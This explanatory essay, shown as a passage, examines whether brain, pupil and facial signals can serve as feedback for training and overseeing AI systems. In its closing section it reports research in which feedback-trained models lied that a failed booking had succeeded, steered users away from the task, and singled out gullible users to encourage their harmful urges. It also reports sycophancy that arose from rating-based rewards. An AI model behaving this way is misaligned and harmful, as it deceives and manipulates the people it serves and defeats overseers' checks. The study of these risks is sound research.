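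These gains can't be used to measure how much the EEG contributed, because they are relative to the first image. The EEG was used only to determine whether to try again, while the second model was used to choose what to change. A system that always rewrote the prompt four or five times might have improved just as much. Isolating the EEG's effect would require a comparison with a loop that makes the same number of attempts without using the EEG.

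Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, made this kind of comparison for text, using EEG from 12 people who had read roughly 400 sentences from film reviews. Their decoder, a language model given both the words and the EEG, judged which of two sentences was more positive. With the words alone, it was right 79.3% of the time. Adding the EEG raised this to 82.9%, while adding random numbers instead lowered it to 75.4%. The EEG therefore contained relevant information, but most of the decoder's accuracy came from the words.

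They then used the decoder's choices to train a small text generator, GPT-2-large, to write more positive film reviews. It did about as well as, or slightly better than, versions trained on human ratings or on the words-only decoder. The training may have made it too positive. Given the start of a complaint about needing a 77-minute film, it continued with "Absolutely!" and praise. The researchers, not the readers, had decided that positive sentences should count as preferred, and a person can recognise that a sentence is positive without wanting to read more like it.

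EEG added less in a harder comparison. For *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a dataset released in 2026, 21 people compared pairs of answers from AI models that work with both images and text. Real EEG again did better than random noise, and it seemed more closely related to human preferences than to preferences supplied by an AI model. But combining the EEG with existing reward models did not beat using the reward models alone.

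EEG may help when the other evidence is weak, which would explain both results. Harada and Oseki trained their decoder on only a few hundred sentences, so it may have had room to improve. A reward model that has already learned from many human comparisons can predict much of what the EEG would add. The tasks also differed, and the researchers describe their attempt at combining the signals as exploratory, so a better method might still find a benefit. For now, the evidence that brain data carries some information about preferences is much stronger than the evidence that it improves on what developers already have.

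### What a decoded response means

These studies mostly start with something known, such as a robot's error or a pressed button, and measure the brain response that goes with it. A developer has to reason in the other direction, from the response to what the person thinks. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. It can go wrong because a response that almost always follows an error may also follow many other things.

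Bayes' rule shows how much the response should change the developer's mind. Let $D$ mean that the reviewer disapproves of an answer, and let $R$ mean that the decoder reports an error response. Then

$$P(D \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(R \mid D)\,P(D) + P(R \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

Suppose she disapproves of one answer in ten, and the decoder reports an error response for 80% of those answers and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 80 of the 100 she disapproves of, but also 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 flags, or about 31%, are right.

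The same decoder's flags would be correct much more often in a typical experiment. Zhang and colleagues balanced their data so that people were satisfied with half of the images, and Santaniello and colleagues also balanced good and poor performance. With a 50–50 split, about 80% of the decoder's flags would be correct. A reviewer checking a good AI model will mostly see good answers, so the share of flags that are false alarms rises as the model improves.

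A better decoder can remove only the false alarms that come from misreading the EEG. The rest of the 180 may be real brain responses to something else, such as an odd word, a difficult sentence or a noise in the corridor. Suppose these real responses account for half of the false alarms. A perfect decoder that caught all 100 answers she disapproves of would still raise 90 wrong flags, so only 53% of its flags would be right.

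Adding reviewers can help. If a second reviewer with the same opinions reads the same answer and the decoder flags her response too, the chance that they disapprove rises from 31% to 64%. But this assumes that false alarms are independent across reviewers. If an unusual but correct word surprises everyone who reads it, ten reviewers could produce ten false alarms.

Brain activity can be weak evidence of what a person is doing mentally. In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack applied Bayes' rule to a database of published brain-imaging experiments to test inferences from Broca's area, which researchers have linked to language since the nineteenth century. If the chance that a person was doing a language task was 50% beforehand, activity there raised it to only 69%.

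Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by separating responses that earlier decoders grouped together. Uko (2026), in *Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent*, described a system that detects a person's unspoken "That's not what I meant" from brainwaves. The article appears to be based on *Neural Value Alignment*, which a team from the Korean university KAIST and Microsoft Research Asia published in August 2026. The team recorded EEG while people watched an AI system perform tasks, and found different patterns when the system pursued the wrong goal than when it pursued the right goal in an unexpected way. The system would respond to the first pattern by reconsidering what the person wants, and to the second by keeping the goal and changing its method.

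This distinction would help, because a system can't determine from a single error signal what to change. KAIST's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the decoder's accuracy, and the results on how quickly the system adapts come from simulations. Both patterns are also ambiguous in a more basic way, because they are prediction errors, which occur when events differ from what a person expected, and the expectation may be wrong. Someone who expects a robot to go left around an obstacle may show the response when it goes right, even if going right is safer and she would agree a moment later.

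Even a correct reading of disapproval doesn't settle what the system should do. In *When Noticing Is Not a Command*, Nguyen and Mayer (2026) discuss this problem for household cleaning robots that read EEG. A person who notices a dirty patch on the floor may not want the robot to clean it now. Nguyen and Mayer propose that the robot use the signal to guess what the person wants, then let her confirm or veto the guess.

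### Why a scowl does not identify anger

Faces raise the same problem, and psychologists have studied them for much longer. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reviewed research on whether people reliably make a particular face when they feel a particular emotion, and whether they make that face only when they feel it. These questions correspond respectively to $P(R \mid D)$ and $P(R \mid \text{not } D)$ in Bayes' rule.

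Facial expressions are an unreliable guide to emotion. Adults scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. At other times they frown, cry, smile or keep still, depending on the situation. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or confusion. The link between expression and emotion varies between cultures as well.

Suppose an AI model's answers annoy a reviewer 5% of the time, and she scowls at 30% of those answers. She also scowls at 10% of the rest because she's concentrating. In 1,000 answers, she scowls 15 times from annoyance and 95 times from concentration. If a camera system detected every scowl and counted each one as annoyance, about 86% of its alarms would be false, and it would still miss 35 of the 50 annoying answers. Better scowl detection wouldn't reduce these errors, since the system already detects every scowl.

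Facial expressions can still be useful when a system has more information about the situation. A scowl that appears as a reviewer reaches a known factual error is better evidence than a scowl alone, because the developer has reason to expect a reaction there. The same is true of brain responses and pupil responses. But the additional evidence comes from knowing about the answer, which is often what the developer hoped to learn from the reviewer.

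### Where the labels come from

Every decoder whose training is described above learned from labels that people gave deliberately. In the robot and blood-flow studies, researchers decided what counted as an error. Harada and Oseki took their labels from a collection of sentences that other people had already rated as positive, neutral or negative. Zhang and colleagues used the button presses of the people wearing the cap. So even when one of these systems reads a person's brain signals without asking her anything, it relies on an earlier deliberate judgment, hers or someone else's.

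The decoder can therefore inherit errors in those judgments. As in ordinary preference training, random slips do less damage than consistent errors. If a person accidentally presses the wrong button one time in ten, her slips have no relation to her EEG, so the decoder can't learn them. With enough data, it could become more accurate than her button presses. The test results wouldn't show this, because even a perfect decoder would appear to be wrong 10% of the time when scored against the same presses.

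Suppose the reviewer presses "Satisfied" whenever an answer sounds confident, without checking it. The decoder will learn to label her brain's response to confident writing as satisfaction, and more data will only make it better at this. It would then reward the AI model for sounding confident, just as her ratings did, while seeming to be an independent check on them.

Training decoders to predict ratings creates a problem for the claim that brain signals are more truthful than ratings. The claim is most interesting when the decoder and the rating disagree, as when a reviewer approves an answer while her EEG shows an error response. But training treats each disagreement as a decoder error and adjusts the decoder to disagree less. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to rate each image twice and left out the images on which they changed their minds, because mixed feelings don't produce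 a clear brain response. That is reasonable for building a decoder, but it removes many of the cases where a second source of evidence would be most useful.

A dishonest rater can also use labels to mislead the decoder. She may be unable to fake her brain response, but she can fake her button presses if the system needs them for calibration. Suppose she wants shorter answers and presses "Unsatisfied" for every long one during calibration. The decoder will learn to classify her brain activity during long answers as dissatisfaction, and will continue to do so after she stops pressing buttons. Decoders have been found to transfer poorly between people, so a system may need some labels from each new person, which increases this risk.

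The decoders in the robot studies avoid this problem. Each worked on a person whose data it had not been trained on, and the researchers, not the viewers, defined the errors. The drawback, as with the blood-flow labels, is that the decoder learns the researchers' standard. Almost everyone shares that standard when a robot drops a can, but reviewers may not share it when they judge an answer to a political or medical question.

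A fairer test of truthfulness would compare both signals with a third source that depends on neither. Developers could show reviewers answers with known mistakes, as Zhu and colleagues did with image descriptions, record each reviewer's rating and EEG, and count how often each signal detected the mistakes. For questions of taste, they could ask the reviewer to judge the answer again a day later, without time pressure, and check whether her EEG or her first click better predicted her second judgment. They would have to train the decoder on separate material, so that it did not learn to match the clicks it was being compared with.

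## Whether the body registers errors a person does not report

Involuntary signals would be most valuable if a reviewer's brain or pupils responded to mistakes that she misses, or notices but doesn't mention. Her ratings would not reflect these mistakes, so a sensor might be the only way to find them. Psychologists have looked for such responses in people shown the wrong choice, a fake face or a liar.

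### Raters who defend an answer they rejected

In 2005, psychologists asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of 15 rounds, the psychologists used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, people failed to point out 87% of these swaps at the time and still had not detected 70% after the experiment. Some justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

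*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried the same trick on people rating AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer, headed "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for reasons. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. The workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

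Workers did not report 91% of the swaps, but such clear cases of invented reasons were much rarer. Wu used AI models to sort the explanations by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand. Only 21% described the answer swapped in, while 34.5% described the answer the worker had chosen. Another 35.5%, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to trace.

Wu interprets the 34.5% as implicit memory, meaning the original choice shaped the explanation without the worker realising anything was wrong. But a worker who knew the page was wrong might also have ignored it and explained her real choice. Nine workers who hadn't pointed out any swaps later described the trick in a questionnaire.

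Wu also tested how reversed choices affect training, using about 160,000 public comparisons of AI answers. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, and trained a small and a larger reward model on each version. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the pairs were reversed for the small model's training, and about 33% for the larger model's. The small model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scored the preferred answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the training pairs reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. As with random slips, the preferred answer usually still scores higher, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily overlook the reversals.

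The smaller gaps still mattered when Wu used the reward models to choose between answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, took the one that each reward model scored highest, and judged it with a model trained on the original data. The chosen answers got worse as the share of reversed pairs rose. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and the chosen answers were no better than random picks. The faulty model's own scores still kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

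Wu set these percentages, so they don't indicate how often real labels are reversed. In the rating task, the website recorded each choice before swapping it, so missed swaps did no harm to the data. Still, the 91% suggests that raters are a poor safeguard when something else reverses their choices. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

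### Did they not know, or did they say nothing?

Wu's workers wore no sensors, so the experiment can't show whether their bodies responded to the swaps. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues measured pupil size during a similar task. In their first experiment, 41 people chose which of two colour photographs they thought had scored higher in a photography contest. In eight of 30 rounds, the screen then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds before they explained their choice.

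People pointed out 56% of the swaps as they happened. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and asked them to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet, they correctly marked 83% of the ones they had not pointed out. Their pupils had also widened more on swapped rounds than on ordinary ones, and the researchers found no difference in widening between the swaps people mentioned and the ones they didn't.

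The participants gave ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. Of the ten who never mentioned a swap, nine thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made a mistake. One person reacted to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that" but still gave reasons for choosing the photograph.

The second experiment gives more support to the idea that the body registers something the person doesn't know. It used black-and-white photographs of unfamiliar faces, and its 23 participants pointed out 60% of the swaps. This time they could later identify only 29% of the others. Their pupils widened even on swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified afterwards. The first experiment had only 16 usable rounds of this kind, and the widening on them was too small to distinguish from chance.

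However, unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so a participant may have noticed a swap but forgotten by the end which face it involved. All 22 participants who answered the question said they had noticed the changes. If the memory test wrongly classes some noticed swaps as unnoticed, the wide pupils on those rounds raise the average for the unnoticed swaps. *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* lists small samples and this kind of after-the-fact sorting as problems in research on unconscious influences.

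Other researchers have interpreted similar pupil data differently. *Observing and manipulating preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015) compared people's eye movements and pupils on swaps they detected and swaps they missed. In a 2023 study, Pärnamets and others found that pupils widened on unreported swaps too. They attributed this to mental effort and concluded that people were unaware of the swaps. Grassi and colleagues point out that the 2023 study had no memory test, so it couldn't distinguish swaps people missed from swaps they noticed but didn't report.

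Research on eyewitnesses gives some support to the view that people who don't report an error often haven't noticed it. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that warnings helped people detect swaps sooner but not more often. If people had mostly noticed the swaps and kept quiet out of politeness, the warnings should have led more of them to speak up.

Whether people notice a swap they don't report probably depends on the material. They remember distinctive photographs well and often choose to say nothing when one is swapped, but they may lose track of unfamiliar faces. Two AI answers to the same question can be as hard to tell apart as two strangers' faces, so Wu's workers may have missed more swaps than the people choosing between photographs did.

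The two explanations call for different remedies in oversight. If the reviewer doesn't know anything is wrong, asking her won't help, and a sensor could provide information that nobody has yet. The system could then show her the answer again so she can look for the problem. She couldn't confirm the signal from memory, though, because she never knew what caused it.

If she knows and says nothing, the sensor only recovers what she could have told the developer. A button labelled "this isn't the answer I chose", with a promise that using it won't affect her pay, might work as well and cost much less. She may have had a good reason to stay silent. Some participants in the pupil study were nearly indifferent between the photographs and happy to accept either. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) found that people who accept a swapped face can also come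 to prefer it in later choices. If the reviewer has changed her mind like this, a system that treats her widened pupils as an objection would restore a preference she no longer has.

### Fake faces and liars

A person can notice a swap only if she remembers what she chose. A reviewer more often has to notice an error in the material itself, such as a false sentence. Experiments with computer-generated faces are closer to the reviewer's task.

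Moshel, Robinson and colleagues (*Are you for real?*, 2022) showed real and AI-generated faces to two groups. Online participants saw each face for a fifth of a second and pressed a button for "real" or "fake". Another 22 people wore an EEG cap while the images appeared at five per second, and their only task was to watch for a dot that turned red. The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish the brain's responses to real and fake faces, then tested it on faces left out of its training.

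For the most realistic fakes, the decoder's accuracy peaked at 52.1%, compared with 50% for chance, about 200 milliseconds after the face appeared. The effect was small but reliable across people, and it disappeared when the faces were upside down. The online group called 63% of the fakes fake, but they also called 69% of the real faces fake, so they were right about 47% of the time, which is worse than chance.

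The University of Sydney's press release on this research, *Your brain is better at busting deepfakes than you* (2022), takes its title from this contrast. But people who are consistently wrong still have information about the right answer. If the researchers had swapped the button labels, the same presses would have been right about 53% of the time, slightly more often than the decoder. The participants apparently saw some difference between the real and fake faces, but took the fakes for the real ones.

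The decoder also had an advantage over the online participants, because the researchers trained it on correctly labeled faces and gave the participants no such training. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) reports that five minutes of training improved people's performance in a study with 664 participants. A fairer comparison would train people and the decoder on the same examples.

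More recent fakes produce a similar pattern. Proverbio and Dosaikina (2026), in *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces*, recorded EEG from 30 people, and analysed data from 26, as they viewed 440 faces and watched for an occasional bluish one. Several brain responses were larger on average for the AI-generated faces. A separate group of 25 people had identified only 33% of the fakes. The researchers conclude that the brain is sensitive to a face's artificial origin even when people can't identify it. However, another group had rated the artificial faces as more attractive and more familiar than the real ones. The larger responses may therefore reflect attractiveness or familiarity, and a beautiful real face might produce them too.

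In *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney, 2014), people watched videos of suspects in a mock theft. All the suspects denied taking $100, but half had taken it. When the viewers judged who was lying, they were right 49.6% of the time, no better than chance.

In a second task, they sorted words such as "honest" and "deceitful" into groups for truth and lies. Before each word, a suspect's photograph appeared too briefly for them to notice. They sorted the words slightly faster when the photograph matched, for instance when a liar's face came before "deceitful". The researchers concluded that indirect measures detect lies more accurately than asking people directly, and newspapers advised readers to trust their instincts.

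### How a reliable average can give poor guesses

Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg noticed that the researchers had compared two different quantities. The researchers had counted how often viewers' direct answers about individual suspects were right, but had tested the reaction times for a difference between two averages. Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy*, argue that a difference in averages can be real without helping anyone judge a single case. They published the objection in *Psychological Science* the following year.

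Suppose a brain response is larger after false sentences than after true ones by 0.1 standard deviations, or a tenth of how much the response normally varies from one sentence to the next. A researcher records 40 people, each reading 100 true and 100 false sentences, and the difference is the same for everyone.

Averaging removes most of the variation. The uncertainty in the overall difference, called its standard error, is

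$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{40 \times 100}} \approx 0.022$$

standard deviations. The usual test statistic, $t$, divides the difference by this uncertainty:

$$t = \frac{0.1}{0.022} \approx 4.5$$

If there were no real difference, a value this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. If the difference varied from person to person, $t$ would be smaller.

Now suppose a developer wants to use the response to decide whether one person has just read a false sentence. If the responses follow the familiar bell curve and half of the sentences are false, the best rule is to guess "false" whenever the response is above the midpoint between the two averages. That rule is right with probability

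$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.1}{2}\right) \approx 0.52$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The developer would be right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin. Recording four times as many sentences would double $t$ to about 9 and make the finding look much more impressive, but each guess would still be right only 52% of the time.

The lie-detection data were weaker than this example. People were 4.4 milliseconds faster on average when the photograph matched the word, but their reaction times typically varied by 146.5 milliseconds, so the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations. When Franz and von Luxburg used each reaction time to guess whether the photograph and the word matched, one method was right 50.6% of the time and another 49.3%. Even when they chose the best cut-off for each person after seeing the data, accuracy reached only 54%. The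 Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection* reports that the original researchers declined the journal's invitation to respond.

Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, show how easily the mistake arises. Newborn boys weigh slightly more than girls, so someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55% of the time. If the same person writes down the weights of 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls, the two averages differ clearly. A researcher might then think the written weights reveal more about sex than the guesses do, although both come from the same information.

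An indirect measure, such as reaction time, has an "indirect task advantage" if it distinguishes individual cases better than the person's direct answer. To test for this, researchers have to turn both measures into guesses about single cases and compare how often the guesses are right. Meyen and colleagues did this when they repeated a famous 1998 experiment, in which people decide whether a visible number is larger or smaller than five just after another number has flashed by almost too fast to see. The 24 participants were 12 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of five, a highly significant difference. But guesses based on their reaction times were right 54.9% of the time, the same as the participants' direct judgments of the hidden number.

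A small direct test can make people seem to know nothing. When the researchers kept only seven participants and their first 112 trials, as in the original experiment, the direct result was no longer statistically significant. Direct tests also tend to ask for a yes or no, which discards how confident the person is, whereas reaction times and brain responses are recorded across their full range. A developer could keep that information by asking reviewers how sure they are.

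Meyen and colleagues also re-examined 15 influential studies and found hardly any evidence of an indirect task advantage. Yaron (2025) says the field is moving back towards a narrower view of what people can process unconsciously. None of this rules out such processing, and Meyen and Franz propose stronger tests for it in *Better evidence for unconscious priming*.

### Comparing the body's signal with the person's answer

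When both measures are scored on single cases, none of these studies shows the body doing clearly better than the person.

| What people had to detect | Accuracy of the involuntary or indirect signal | Accuracy of people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Liars (Franz and von Luxburg) | 49–51% | 49.6% |
| Hidden numbers (Meyen and colleagues) | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Realistic fake faces (Moshel and colleagues) | 52.1% at best | 47%, or 53% with the labels reversed |
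| Swapped photographs (Grassi and colleagues) | 65.5% | 91% when asked afterwards |
| Swapped faces (Grassi and colleagues) | 60.8% | 67% when asked afterwards |

The pupil study is least vulnerable to the statistical objection, because its researchers tested single rounds and set each person's cut-off using only other people's data. Pupil size identified swapped rounds clearly more often than chance. It could not predict whether the person would mention the swap, which is consistent with people noticing many of the swaps they didn't mention.

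The last column for that study is the average of the share of swaps that people marked in the memory test and the share of other rounds that they correctly left unmarked. People had an advantage on this test because they already knew about the swaps. But their unprompted remarks were probably also more accurate than their pupils. They pointed out 56% of the swapped photographs, and if they seldom complained about photographs they had really chosen, their accuracy on the same measure was close to 78%.

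The objection applies most directly to Proverbio and Dosaikina's study, which compared average brain responses. Those averages don't show how well anyone could identify a single fake from one viewer's EEG. Wu's experiment doesn't depend on averages, because Wu classified every explanation individually.

A small average difference could still be useful if many people read the same answer. With a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, combining the responses of 100 readers would raise the accuracy of a guess from 52% to about 69%, if their random variation is independent. This may be practical for checking a fixed set of test answers, but not for a conversation that only one person reads. The developer should also compare the result with 100 ordinary votes, which also become more accurate when combined. Franz and von Luxburg tried several ways of combining trials in the lie-detection data,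 but none helped because the reaction times of liars and truth-tellers still overlapped too much.

An involuntary signal can still be useful for oversight if it is less accurate than the reviewer, as long as it catches some errors she doesn't report without raising too many false alarms. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 answers she reviews are wrong, and she reports 28 of them. A pupil decoder that is right 65% of the time for both wrong and correct answers would catch about 14 of the 22 errors she missed. It would also raise about 330 false alarms on the 950 correct answers, so someone would have to check roughly 25 alarms for each unreported error it caught. That could be worth the effort when a missed error would be seriously harmful, but in most cases it would be easier to start by asking the reviewer directly.

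The decoder is more useful if it catches errors that the reviewer misses. In the image-description study by Zhu and colleagues, however, the brain signal was weaker on the errors that people missed.

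## How an AI system can exploit responses people do not control

The researchers who measured responses to fake faces and swapped photographs chose their material in advance and didn't change it based on how people reacted. But if a developer trains an AI system by rewarding it for a certain pupil or brain response, the system will gradually produce more of whatever triggers that response, whether or not its answers improve. Reviewers who can't fake the response usually can't suppress it either, even once the system has learned to trigger it.

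### Why reflexes are easy to trigger

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red stick with white bands near the tip than at a realistic model of a gull's head. He also described an oystercatcher, a wading bird, trying to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli because they produce a stronger response than the natural object does.

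The chick responds to a few features, such as redness and thinness, which in a nest almost always belong to a parent. The response therefore usually directs the chick to its parent, but a person can trigger it with a thin red stick.

In 1978, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that animal signals often work by manipulating the receiver instead of informing it. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, partly because the chick's rapid call sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. The cuckoo depends on the warbler's genuine urge to feed. Biologists call it sensory exploitation when a signal evolves to use a response that receivers already have.

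This limits how useful an index, such as the tiger's scratch mark, can be for oversight. The mark is good evidence about the tiger because the tiger made it. Developers want to judge the AI model, but they measure the reviewer's pupil, and they can't tell from its size what the model did to cause the response.

Krebs and Dawkins described an arms race in which receivers evolve resistance to manipulation. A reviewer's reflexes can't evolve during a training run, so she can resist manipulation only by noticing it and adjusting her judgment.

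Some involuntary signals would be harder to exploit than others. If only a factual error could produce a particular brain response, a system could avoid the response only by avoiding errors. A response with several causes is easier to exploit, because the system can supply whichever cause is easiest. Zhu and colleagues found that errors people miss tend to draw weaker brain responses, so a system penalized for those responses might learn to make errors that are hard to spot.

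### When a worse answer scores higher

Suppose answer A scores 8 out of 10 for quality and 2 for arousal, meaning it hardly excites or alarms the reader. Answer B scores 5 for quality and 9 for arousal. A signal that averages quality and arousal gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 7, so training favours B.

More generally, if arousal has a weight of $w$ and quality has the rest, the scores are

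$$A = 8(1-w) + 2w = 8 - 6w, \qquad B = 5(1-w) + 9w = 5 + 4w$$

B scores higher whenever $w$ is above 0.3. Someone giving a deliberate rating may feel the same alarm while reading B, but she can notice that the wording caused it and discount it. She doesn't have to discount it completely, because A still scores higher as long as arousal makes up less than 30% of her rating. A pupil camera can't make this correction. The developer could try to subtract the effect of arousal afterwards, but would need to know how much of each pupil response came from arousal rather than quality.

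Training makes the problem worse because some changes are easier to make than others. Suppose the system can add one point of quality by checking a fact, or three points of arousal by opening with a warning. If the score weights quality and arousal equally, checking the fact raises it by 0.5 and the warning raises it by 1.5. The system will therefore learn to write warnings, even if the exciting answers were usually also the good ones before training. Data from that earlier period would have made the signal look accurate, just as a study of gull nests would have made pecking look like a reliable way to find parents.

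Deliberate ratings have an advantage in this example only if the rater notices her arousal and corrects for it. Evidence from real and simulated users suggests that people often don't.

### Chatbots rewarded for users' reactions

An early large test ran on Chai Research's app, where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) relied mainly on behavioural signals. They counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking or didn't press the button for a different reply. They trained a reward model on millions of past replies to predict these events. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies to each message, usually four, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. The team did not retrain the chatbot itself.

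The researchers compared three versions of a chatbot against the same chatbot without a reward model. Retention is the share of new users still using the app on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

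Rewarding the chatbot for continued conversation produced the longest conversations, but rewarding it for replies that users accepted without asking for another increased retention about twice as much. Both signals are behavioural, but asking for another reply is closer to a judgment, because people usually do it when they dislike the first one. Conversation length also depends on things other than reply quality. For example, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

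Irvine and colleagues also tried star ratings, which users give deliberately. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings, the highest available, had no clear effect on conversation length. It may have had little to learn from, since 84% of the ratings were four stars.

The experiment shows that a developer can increase a behavioural signal considerably just by choosing among a few replies. It doesn't show that the chatbot exploited anyone, because the team didn't ask users whether they were glad to have spent the extra time.

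*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a deliberate signal, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and much stronger training. AI models played the users, so the results depend on how realistic their ratings were. The researchers started with a small AI model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They repeatedly collected conversations and trained the model to give more of the replies that got a thumbs-up and fewer of those that got a thumbs-down.

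In one task, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model trained on the remaining data stopped lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

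In another task, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users were gullible and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to act on these urges. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

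Deliberate feedback failed for a different reason in each task. Users who wanted to book a trip gave sincere ratings but didn't have the information to judge what had happened. In the therapy task, most users gave low ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, and so received good advice, but their ratings didn't protect the gullible 2%. An involuntary signal could make that vulnerable group much larger, because most people's pupils widen when they read something alarming, while only some people will reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit.

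In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account measures how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

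Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users. It checked deliberate signals, such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side comparisons, and behavioural ones, such as how much people used the model, and the results looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, although nobody had specifically identified sycophancy in the hands-on tests. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

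The testers' remarks were deliberate judgments, like the ratings, but the testers had the advantage of spending a long time with the model and knowing the company's written standards for its behaviour. A user who presses thumbs-up is reacting to one reply, and a flattering reply can seem pleasant until the user has seen many like it.

### When the system and the brain both adapt

An AI system that reads brain signals might also change the brain that produces them. Neurofeedback is a training method that gives people live information about their brain activity so that they learn to change it. In covert neurofeedback, people don't know what they are learning, and sometimes don't know that the feedback comes from their brain.

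*Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time NeuroFeedback* (Ramot, Kimmich and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 17 autistic people lay in an fMRI scanner and tried to uncover a hidden picture. The researchers told them the task was a puzzle. Every two seconds, a computer compared activity in three brain regions with the previous measurement. If the two target regions had changed in the same direction and the third in the opposite direction, a piece of the picture appeared with a cheerful sound.

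The participants did this for less than two and a half hours over four days. By the last day, activity in the two target regions had become more closely correlated, and 15 of the 17 people had changed in the intended direction on a measure combining all three regions. In exit interviews, people guessed that the study was about focus, emotions or multitasking, and nobody described anything like the real rule. They had tried breathing in patterns, doing arithmetic and staring at empty parts of the screen. They didn't complete significantly more puzzles on the last day than on the first, so they had little sign from their scores that anything had changed.

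The feedback had limits. Ramot and colleagues also rewarded ten people without autism for a pattern that runs against the usual connections between these regions, and these participants showed no significant change.

Other experiments have changed people's judgments. Furnari, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback*, review a study that made people like particular faces more or less without affecting how they felt about other faces. Another study raised or lowered people's confidence in a visual task without changing how well they did it. These participants knew they were receiving neurofeedback but not what it was training. The confidence result is the most worrying for oversight, because a reviewer made more confident this way might approve more answers without being any better at checking them.

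In all of these studies, researchers chose the target and programmed the reward. An AI system that adapts to a reviewer's EEG could create a similar loop unintentionally. Suppose an assistant learns to give shorter, friendlier answers whenever its decoder reports a weak error response. The reviewer then gets a more pleasant answer each time her brain responds weakly to a mistake. Over several months, her brain might learn to respond less to mistakes in general. This is speculative, and the reward would be much less direct than a puzzle piece appearing within seconds. But if it happened, the decoder would report fewer errors, and the assistant would seem to be improving.

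Systems can already adjust what people see to fit a brain signal. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to memorise a picture and then view a series of others while wearing an EEG cap. The system used their EEG to select or generate images that might evoke a brain response like the one to the memorised picture. Over ten rounds, people rated the images as more and more similar to that picture. When the team checked whether the EEG scores matched the ratings, the recordings from four of the ten people were too poor to use.

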